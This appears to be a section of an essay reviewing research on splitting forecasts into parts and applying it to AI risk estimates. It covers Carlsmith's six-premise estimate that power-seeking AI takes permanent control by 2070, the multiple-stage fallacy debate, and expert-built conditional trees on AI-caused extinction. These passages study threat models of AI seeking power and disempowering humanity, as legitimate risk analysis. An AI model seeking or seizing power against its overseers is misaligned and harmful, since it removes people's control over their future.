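Splitting also made people less confident, which slightly improved their calibration. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. Those who split the question expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Splitting made people slightly less likely to get within 10% of the truth, but it helped them avoid enormous errors.

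### When splitting works

People have little feel for very large numbers and tend to guess far too low. Three-quarters of the people who guessed the number of car accidents directly said about 1.5 million or fewer, when the answer was 24 million. Experts have trouble too. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that a misprint in the 1975 paper turned the 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and that other researchers cited the figure without questioning it. Splitting a question helps when it replaces a very large number with several numbers that people have some sense of.

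For splitting to help, the parts therefore have to be easier to estimate than the whole, which is why it failed for the question about Argentine immigrants. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000. After splitting, it ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. The split version included the population of the United States, which the median person got wrong by a factor of two, although the correct answer was only about one in 90,000 of that population. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people disagreed as much about each part as about the original question, so splitting had replaced one hard question with several. In the wheat problem, the parts were easier than the whole, and the spread of the middle half of the answers shrank from about 2,000-fold to about eightfold.

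The second condition is that the errors in the parts are not in the same direction. Overestimating two parts by 20% each makes the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), while overestimating one by 20% and underestimating the other by 20% makes it only 4% too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that correlated errors are a particular danger when the parts are multiplied.

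A little algebra shows how demanding the two conditions are. Multiplying estimates adds their errors on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a question has *k* parts, that each has a typical error of σ on that scale, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Then

typical error of the product = σ × √(k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ])

With four parts and independent errors (ρ = 0), the product has a typical error of 2σ, so splitting beats a direct estimate only if each part is less than half as uncertain as the whole. If the errors always move together (ρ = 1), the typical error is 4σ, and each part has to be less than a quarter as uncertain. With more parts, each one has to be even less uncertain.

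Someone deciding whether to split a question won't know these errors in advance. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying both methods on a small group first and answering directly if the direct estimates agree more closely. But people can agree on a wrong answer. In MacGregor and Armstrong's data, the direct guesses about car accidents agreed more closely than the split ones, so anyone following this rule would have rejected the split that helped most.

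Their simpler advice is to ask people how much they know about the topic, since these ratings ranked the questions in almost the same order as people's ratings of their likely accuracy. The psychologist Jonathan Baron had reached a similar conclusion in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?* (1991). He argued that splitting a problem extends a person's thinking, so it will help where the thinking is otherwise poor and may get in the way where it is adequate.

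Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to check answers they were given by splitting the questions into parts themselves. The participants learned to make useful splits, but a false belief about one part could seriously bias the result.

### Experiments that found no gain

Other researchers got less encouraging results, some with questions much like the ones above. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, tested a way of splitting questions that analysts often recommend, which is to estimate how likely a cause is to produce an effect and then work backwards. They first asked 107 engineering students yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they were married and whether they were wearing a wedding ring. Then they paid 58 graduate students to estimate the proportions. A graduate student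 could estimate directly what share of the ring-wearers were married, or the researchers could calculate that share with Bayes' theorem from the student's estimates of how many people were married and how many of the married and unmarried wore rings.

The two methods were about equally accurate. The calculated estimate was more accurate in five of the nine comparisons where the difference was statistically significant. The researchers had expected reasoning from cause to effect to do better, and concluded that dividing a problem into parts does not always improve the estimate.

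Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, used a task closer to ordinary forecasting. They asked 36 people for probabilities of real events, including compound events in which several things had to happen. They then compared each person's direct forecast of a compound event with one calculated from that person's forecasts of its parts. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. People whose probabilities were logically consistent were also not reliably more accurate. Making a forecaster's probabilities consistent is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

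The most direct challenge came from Henrion, Fischer and Mullin in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). They asked people for a range of values for each of several almanac quantities, including a low value with only a 1% chance of being above the truth and a high value with only a 1% chance of being below it. One group estimated the quantities directly, another used parts that the experimenters chose, and a third chose their own parts. Splitting didn't significantly improve accuracy or calibration, and it made no difference who chose the parts. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, and the truth often exceeded their highest value, while people who split tended to guess too high, and the truth often fell below their lowest value.

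MacGregor and Armstrong report that the people in this experiment rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. If so, finding the parts easier does not guarantee better estimates. In a study by Hora and colleagues from the same year, however, splitting improved the estimates of three quantities with answers of at least eight digits, including the yearly sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii.

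The reversed bias also appears in MacGregor and Armstrong's data, although they don't discuss it. For the shoes, the wheat and the Argentine immigrants, at least three-quarters of the split estimates were too high. A likely reason is that many splits ask for percentages, and people avoid extreme ones. In 65% of cases in Burns and Pearl's study, the true proportion was closer to 0% or 100% than the average estimate was. Someone who says 5% when the truth is 0.5% makes the product ten times too big, and they can make it bigger still by overestimating a second small percentage. Errors can therefore go in the same direction even when a person thinks about each part separately.

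### Splitting a probability into cases

In most of these experiments, the researchers multiplied the parts together. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested conditional branches instead, so their study is the closest to how forecasters split yes-or-no questions. In the two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. The students sometimes gave the probability of an answer directly and sometimes split the question by whether a related event was true. When they split it, the researchers combined the parts with the formula for conditional branches.

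The combined probabilities were more accurate by a quadratic score, which belongs to the same family as the Brier score. They were also more reliable, meaning that they changed less when students retook the questionnaire. The paper attributes the gain to the arithmetic, which reduces random error and moderates probabilities that are too extreme.

Both effects follow from the fact that the combined forecast is a weighted average, which can't be more extreme than its most extreme branch. Write *a* for the probability if the related event happens, *b* for the probability if it doesn't, and *p* for the probability of the event. If the three estimates have independent random errors of the same typical size σ, then approximately

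typical error of the combined forecast = σ × √(p² + (1 − p)² + (a − b)²)

In an invented example, Congress has a 60% chance of banning chip sales to China, and Huawei has a 50% chance of doubling its output with a ban and a 30% chance without one. The combined forecast that Huawei doubles its output is 42%. If each estimate is typically off by 10 points, the combined forecast is off by about 7.5. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives how random error in the parts affects random error in the result.

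The formula also shows that the further apart *a* and *b* are, the more an error in *p* affects the answer. In the example, splitting the question stops helping once the branches differ by about 70 points. It helps most when the branches are equal, which means that the related event tells the forecaster nothing and she has estimated the same probability twice and averaged the two. Some of the gain that Kleinmuntz and his colleagues found could therefore come from asking more than once, and a control group that gave two direct estimates would show how much.

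### Newer trials

*Judgmental forecasting*, a 2006 review of 25 years of research by Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, found surprisingly little on splitting forecasts into parts, and few studies that compared split forecasts with those of a control group. In two of those studies, people forecast data such as a company's monthly sales better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, or the effects of several special events one at a time. Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out.

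Two later experiments tested on people whether splitting a question helps, and a third tested something similar. In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain about the next 30 days (*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, 2024). They asked whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition.

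Each person first gave a direct forecast, then estimated the decision-maker's chance of succeeding by acting and the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act. The researchers turned these two numbers into a forecast with four formulas. The simplest predicts with certainty that the decision-maker will act if the first number is higher than the second, and it did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three give less extreme probabilities and did better.

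The gain may have little to do with splitting. One of the three better formulas can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%. Untrained forecasters are often overconfident, so moving their forecasts toward 50% would improve their average Brier score even if the parts contained no useful information. The formulas helped the worst forecasters and hurt the best ones, as hedging would. About half of the recombined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The experiment's 288 direct forecasts concerned only three events.

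The results were more encouraging when everyone made a second direct forecast after estimating the parts. About 30% of the answers changed, and the Brier scores of the changed answers improved by 0.05 on average. Thinking about the parts seems to have helped these people even without a formula to combine their estimates, though some might have improved just by taking a second look.

Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, divided the information people used but not the estimate they made. Her 188 participants adjusted a computer's sales forecasts for a supermarket after reading comments from colleagues. Some saw one block of text, and others opened the comments by category. The sorted comments made people less likely to mark a useless comment as useful, but didn't significantly improve average accuracy.

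Sorting made people more cautious, which helped when the computer's forecast already accounted for a promotion and hurt when it didn't. In the first case, the right adjustment was about zero, and the average adjustment fell from 10.6% to 2.9%. In the second, the right adjustment was about 50%, and the average fell from 31.9% to 21.7%.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes a trial in which some people had help from a language model while forecasting six questions. One assistant was prompted to act as a superforecaster and to break hard problems into easier sub-problems. Its users were more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more accurate than users of a second assistant that gave noisy advice. Splitting was only one of several instructions, so the trial can't isolate its effect.

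Many people also believe in splitting questions because good forecasters do it. Gomez and colleagues note that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider it a key to the success of superforecasters. But superforecasters differ from other people in many other ways, and only an experiment that assigns the method at random can show how much of their success it explains.

### What carries over to forecasts about AI

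The evidence is most useful for estimating large quantities, such as the number of advanced AI chips in China at the end of 2028 or the electricity that data centres will use. As with the wheat question, few people have a feel for the total, but they can look up or estimate some of the parts, such as a factory's output or the power one chip draws. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend using the known value wherever one exists, which also keeps one person's mistaken belief from affecting the rest of the calculation.

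Splitting has much less room to help with probabilities of one-off events, since a direct forecast of 30% can't be too low by a factor of 93. The experiments that tested probabilities found anything from no gain to a moderate one, and the gain came from averaging over cases. None showed that multiplying the probabilities of several steps improves a forecast. Very small probabilities might be an exception, since people find them as hard to grasp as very large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million, but they didn't test any question of this kind. It is unknown whether splitting would help someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

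Correlated errors are probably a bigger problem for AI than for wheat. Most of the forecasters in the previous section underestimated AI progress, and a person who underestimates AI in general will tend to err in the same direction at every step. Suppose four events each have a 95% chance, given the earlier ones, and a cautious forecaster says 85% each time. Her estimates multiply to a 52% chance that all four happen, when it should be 81%. Critics call this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and have raised it against Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

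The participants in nearly all of these experiments were students or members of the public, and experts might do better with whole questions. Burns and Pearl compare experts to a pianist, who thinks in scales and chords rather than individual finger movements. But a pianist learns by hearing every wrong note, and nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting the arrival of superintelligence. Baron's condition for splitting to help, that people's thinking is otherwise poor, may therefore well be met. The condition that the parts be easier than the whole is harder to meet. A forecaster who splits the date of superintelligence into the number of breakthroughs it needs and the years each will take may know no more about those than about the date itself. Her split would then be like the one for the Argentine immigrants. Splitting the question by how much computing power companies will have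 in 2030 is more promising, because she can at least look up how fast computing power has been growing.

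## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that humanity will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070, with catastrophic results. Its estimate is one of the most discussed of the danger from AI. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, split the question into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. The experiments in the last section barely tested this method. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

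Carlsmith reasons that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that plans ahead and understands the world would have a reason to gain and keep it, even if its developers never wanted that. He worries that people might be unable to take the power back.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises, with his probability for each, are that by 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build "APS" systems at an affordable cost. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion (advanced capability), make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and understand what they would gain from power over people (strategic awareness). 65%
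2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. 80%
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. 40%
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%
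6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. 95%

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps being true. The 65% at step 4 is the chance of trillion-dollar damage in a world where developers can build APS systems, have strong incentives to, and find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones. The overall chance of such damage by this route is the product of Carlsmith's first four numbers, about 14%. A forecaster who mistakenly entered 14% at step 4 would get a final product of about 1%.

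Subtracting at each step gives the chance that events stop there:

| How things turn out by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody can affordably build APS systems | 35% |
| Developers can, but have no strong incentive to | 13% |
| They have the incentive, but the safe kind is not much harder to build | 31% |
| The safe kind is much harder, but damage stays below $1 trillion | 7% |
| Damage passes $1 trillion, but humanity keeps control | 8% |
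| Humanity loses control, but this is no catastrophe | 0.3% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5% |

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the final number. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He thought the premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. Step 4 is the closest to being resolvable because it includes a sum of money. Step 6 is mostly normative, since it depends on what makes a future valuable.

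Carlsmith's probability for step 1 now looks much too low, given AI's recent results in mathematics and the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027. Companies also compete to sell AI agents, which is evidence for step 2. If both steps were certain, the other four numbers would multiply to 9.9%. But those four can't all stay the same, because the 40% at step 3 took into account that 50 years is a long time to work on the problem, and researchers will have far less time if APS systems arrive in the 2020s.

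### What other people put in the same steps

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities, though not all of them answered every step. The lowest overall estimate was 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The median was about 3% and the average about 17%.

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work, according to its website. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their median forecasts with those of Carlsmith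 and two reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are affordable | 65% | 25% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe kind much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
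| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5%, later over 10% | 0.5% | 65% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is 84 times Aschenbrenner's, and the steps help to locate the disagreement. Step 5 accounts for a factor of almost 5, step 1 for a factor of 3, and the other four together for a factor of less than 6. Aschenbrenner has since moved to much shorter timelines. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", according to *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard*. AGI and APS systems aren't the same thing, but even if he now put step 1 at 100% and kept his other numbers, his product would rise only to 2%.

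The reviewers' overall estimates are of little use for testing the method. Nine reviewers answered every step, and for eight of them the overall estimate almost exactly matches the product of their answers, so they probably just multiplied. The ninth, Kokotajlo, suspected that the method's answers are too low, and his overall estimate was 21 percentage points higher than his product.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for each step. Some of that gap could arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Among the nine reviewers, multiplying the median answers for each step gives 9.6%, but the median of their individual products is 3.5%. A group's median overall estimate can therefore be higher or lower than the product of its medians even if every individual is consistent. Comparing each person's product with their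 own direct estimate is a cleaner test, and Good Judgment's survey did ask forecasters whether the two differed.

Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He also thought that step 6 was largely philosophical, and that a good forecasting record counts for less on such questions. Samotsvety (2022), another group of experienced forecasters, gave much higher numbers than Good Judgment's. Almost all its members put the probability of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more. Its aggregate forecast for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

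### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the same method to a question about timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI.

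| Step, given the ones before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
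| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say this is much lower than their own intuition. The contest's judges had given answers from about 10% to 45% when asked directly about AGI by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that multiplying ten probabilities is bound to give a small result. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover most routes to AGI, and that they conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For example, they assume that a world on the way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. Conditioning can also lower a probability. They think that AGI would make war and regulation more likely, because governments would fear losing power and workers would fear losing their jobs.

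However, the order of the steps seems to count some of the risk of war twice. Step 5 is that companies have massively expanded chip production by 2043. If they have, an invasion of Taiwan presumably hasn't stopped them, but the estimate still includes a further 30% chance of derailment by war. A defender could read step 5 as "would expand production if nothing interfered", and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some steps might work better in another order. Removing all five derailment steps raises the product only to 1.1%.

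At the end of 2026, the first three steps look the most dated. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 bears on the step about algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games is evidence that AI can learn new tasks quickly. The 16% for cost depends on how much computing an AGI needs, and better algorithms have been reducing that quickly. A reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their own predictions quotes a retrospective on older forecasts that also started from computing power. They were about right on spending and hardware prices, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year. At that pace, the same amount of computing does about 27 times as much after three years.

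If the first three steps were certain, the product would be 10%. Step 5 also looks more likely than it did. According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it put the doubling time for newly sold capacity at about nine months. Progress in software is weaker evidence about robots. Derailment by regulation is a real possibility, as Bernie Sanders's data centre bill shows.

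Part of the disagreement with the judges is about what the question means. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take it to require that AGI be deployed at scale by 2043, but the contest's wording can also mean only that such systems exist by then. If they only have to exist, the massive growth in chips and power is unnecessary. Their estimate is also hard to compare with the Metaculus forecasts, whose criteria don't include mass deployment.

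### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky criticised the estimate in early 2016, Trump had already passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four hard stages would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

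Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and describes three errors that cause it. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early steps had happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any event look unlikely. The third error needs only arithmetic:

| Probability given to each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
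|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |

Someone who gives 90% to each of six steps sounds confident, and still ends up close to a coin toss.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares worried that the number of steps had largely determined Carlsmith's 5% estimate. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain gives each step about 50%, which yields 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own quick estimates for Carlsmith's shorter, three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Using all six steps lowered his result to 69%, although he believed the true figure was higher than both.

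The reviewers' numbers illustrate the first error, failing to condition. Suppose a reader thinks each of the nine reviewers who answered every step is equally likely to be right. She should multiply each reviewer's answers together and then average the nine products, which gives an 11.2% probability of catastrophe. If she instead averages the answers at each step and then multiplies the averages, she gets 5.6%. The average answer at step 5, for example, is 53%. But if the first four steps had happened, she should give more weight to the reviewers who had expected them, and those reviewers mostly gave high answers at step 5 too. Weighting each reviewer by the probability he gave to the first four steps raises the answer at step 5 to 74%.

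Carlsmith had noted all three dangers in the report. He called his 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, and thought the figure might need to be a percentage point or two higher. A comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that he still treated the 5% as roughly the whole risk. He also gave a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The closeness of the two results is weak evidence of consistency, because he deliberately made his numbers agree across versions.

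Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid catastrophe, and put the chance of avoiding it at 95%. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because any one item on the list is enough for survival, so each new item gives the optimist another chance to be right. He suggests testing the argument by writing an account of survival in which several things must all go well. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%), which makes survival 22.5% likely. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review, that the framework is built around avoiding disaster instead of reaching safety.

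### Defences of multiplying

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen. It would be silly, for example, to give a high probability to someone winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark. A good set of steps reflects the number of separate uncertainties in the argument. He thought AI risk had at least about three, because people can reasonably disagree about when APS systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make them safe and whether humanity would fail. A direct estimate can hide how much has to go wrong. He also doubted Soares's account of survival, because humanity would have some chance even if one of its three conditions failed. But he found Soares's general point helpful and was considering a higher probability for step 5, because a world with trillion-dollar damage may be closer to a complete loss of control than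 he had assumed.

Yudkowsky also cited an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied many probabilities to judge whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied below Yudkowsky's post that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and knew of no other route that was nearly as likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. His *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes Yudkowsky's three errors as a way to get a model wrong, which is a narrower criticism than calling the method a fallacy. One commenter answered that conditioning is harder than Kaufman allowed. If the first steps of a very unlikely plan succeed, something has probably changed that would improve the odds at nearly every later step. For example, cryonics might have become popular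 and well funded.

The dispute came up again when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He multiplied five steps and got a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. He knew about the fallacy and said he had conditioned properly. He added that people often make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, by forgetting that every additional requirement makes an outcome less likely. Harms, who works at MIRI, replied that intending to condition properly isn't enough. The blogger had justified some steps with an "outside view", a general sense of how uncertain such claims are, and Harms thought this defeated the purpose of imagining a specific world in which the earlier steps have happened.

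His example shows that multiplying probabilities can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one. Someone who gives humanity a cautious-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years has implied a 63% chance of extinction over the century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Harms also listed risks that the five steps leave out, including people misusing an obedient AI and humans gradually losing influence without a takeover.

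There is little direct evidence on who is right. In a small test by niplav (2024), a blogger, the language model GPT-4 answered 100 Metaculus questions both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Its average logarithmic score, where closer to zero is better, was −0.439 for direct answers and −0.206 for multiplied ones. niplav had expected direct answers to score better. But the model had to answer directly with only a number, whereas it worked through the question when multiplying. The gain may therefore have come from thinking longer, as niplav also suspected.

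### The opposite bias

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain a bias in the opposite direction, called the unpacking effect. They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely, and spelling out the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

It also affects experts. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The others saw the same list with three more diagnoses named. On average, they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above"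 on the shorter list. The average probability for gastroenteritis, one of the original two diagnoses, fell from 31% to 16%.

In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students judged only survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate whatever is specified, and that being asked to judge a possibility does not by itself inflate the estimate.

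For AI risk, the effect means that a vivid list of takeover methods, such as engineered viruses, hacked infrastructure and bribed officials, can raise a reader's estimate without giving her any evidence. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes a related point about arithmetic. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, yet few people would think 5% too high for any single route. Optimists can do the same by listing many ways things could turn out fine.

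### Matching the checks to the errors

The easiest check is for the forecaster to write down a direct estimate of the whole event before looking at the steps. If it differs greatly from the product of the steps' probabilities, at least one of the two is wrong, but finding out which one and why takes more specific checks.

To condition better, the forecaster can stop before each step and write down the most likely reason that all the earlier steps happened. If that reason is "AI progress was much faster than I expected", it should change her later answers too. She can also split the estimate by the shared cause, with one set of probabilities for fast progress and another for slow. The conditional trees in the next section do this more systematically.

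Merging steps helps detect answers that stay too close to the middle. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, combining steps 3 and 4 into one question should leave their product about the same. A product that keeps falling as the question is split into more steps suggests that the forecaster is shading answers toward the middle. The test works best when separate groups see different versions, since one person can adjust her answers until they agree, as Carlsmith did.

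To look for routes to catastrophe that the six steps miss, she can take each step where events could stop and estimate the chance that catastrophe happens anyway. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two implies a chance of only about 1–2% in the worlds where one of his premises is false. That may be too low for the 31% of cases in which safe systems aren't much harder to build, because careless developers could still deploy unsafe ones. If the chance there were 5%, those cases alone would add 1.6 percentage points.

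Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, so a forecaster who lists ways to lose control of AI should list ways to keep control in equal detail. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case must also add up to 100%, a check that would have caught the physicians' total of 164%.

None of these checks can settle step 6, because people who agree on every fact may still value the resulting future differently. Reporting that step separately is better. Without step 6, Carlsmith's product is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%, so they differ by a factor of 10 instead of 25.

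## Asking experts which events would change their view of AI risk

Joseph Carlsmith chose the six steps of his estimate himself, so people who repeated the exercise had to fit their own view of the danger into his list. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead asked 24 people which events in the coming decades would most change their estimate of the risk from AI. They turned the answers into forecasting questions and measured how informative the answer to each would be to a forecaster. The project, for the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

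McCaslin and colleagues' ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 at any time before then, with AI as a proximate cause. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe, which could include a permanent AI takeover that left a billion people alive.

### The interviews

Twenty-one of the 24 people interviewed were experts, most of them in AI safety, AI governance or machine learning, and the other three were superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for a probability of extinction, then asked the person to think of events that could happen by 2030 and would raise that probability the most. The person picked the best one and gave a new probability, supposing it had happened. The interviewer repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. People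 who already thought extinction very likely sometimes looked for reassuring events instead. Anyone whose answers led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event has a yes branch and a no branch, and each path ends in an updated probability for the ultimate question. It uses the same arithmetic as the conditional branches in the first section, but with several layers. The events only have to be evidence about whether extinction is coming, not causes of it.

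Interviewees had to consider each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in their tree had happened. The minimum was meant to exclude events that would be alarming but will almost certainly never happen, because these make poor sub-questions. People tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events anyway. McCaslin and colleagues later wondered whether a higher minimum would have worked better, since some interviewees may have treated 10% as a target.

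The researchers found the experts through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the institute's 2022 tournament had put it at 3%. The questions therefore mostly reflect what people worried about AI want to know.

### Turning a worry into a question

One expert worried about AI leaving many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important part of public administration, for example by putting them on a blacklist, and about an inadequate response to the harm. Nobody could score a forecast of that. The researchers turned it into a question about "administrative disempowerment", which resolves as yes if at least one of these things happens in some country by 2030:

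- AI systems keep 1% of the population from all or much of their money for a year, or block domestic access to assets worth 0.5% of national output for as long.
- AI systems prevent 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, for example by revoking passports.
- AI systems restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months.
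- AI systems legally bar more than 5% of citizens from some kinds of housing or employment for a year.

The writers compared several of these thresholds with existing restrictions. For example, about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a criminal conviction, so the threshold for voting is twice that.

The criteria are much clearer than the worry, but they don't cover the same events. They leave out the inadequate response. They also don't require an AI system to do anything its owners dislike, so a government that deliberately used AI to strike its opponents off the electoral roll could count as a yes. So might a faulty AI age check that kept a tenth of a country's people off social media for three months. The writers looked for such mismatches by drafting several versions of each question and imagining cases that would meet the criteria without the worrying event, and cases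 where the event happened without meeting the criteria. If the answer looked too close to certain, they moved a threshold or dropped a condition.

McCaslin and colleagues report producing 75 resolvable questions, although their published list marks at least a dozen of the experts' suggestions as not completed. Many of the finished questions rely on a panel or survey that someone would have to organise, and others rely on one person. For example, the question about whether developers will build Carlsmith's "APS" systems by 2030 resolves as yes if Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that one exists. That is easy to check, but Metaculus would probably reject the question for depending on one person's word.

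### Value of information

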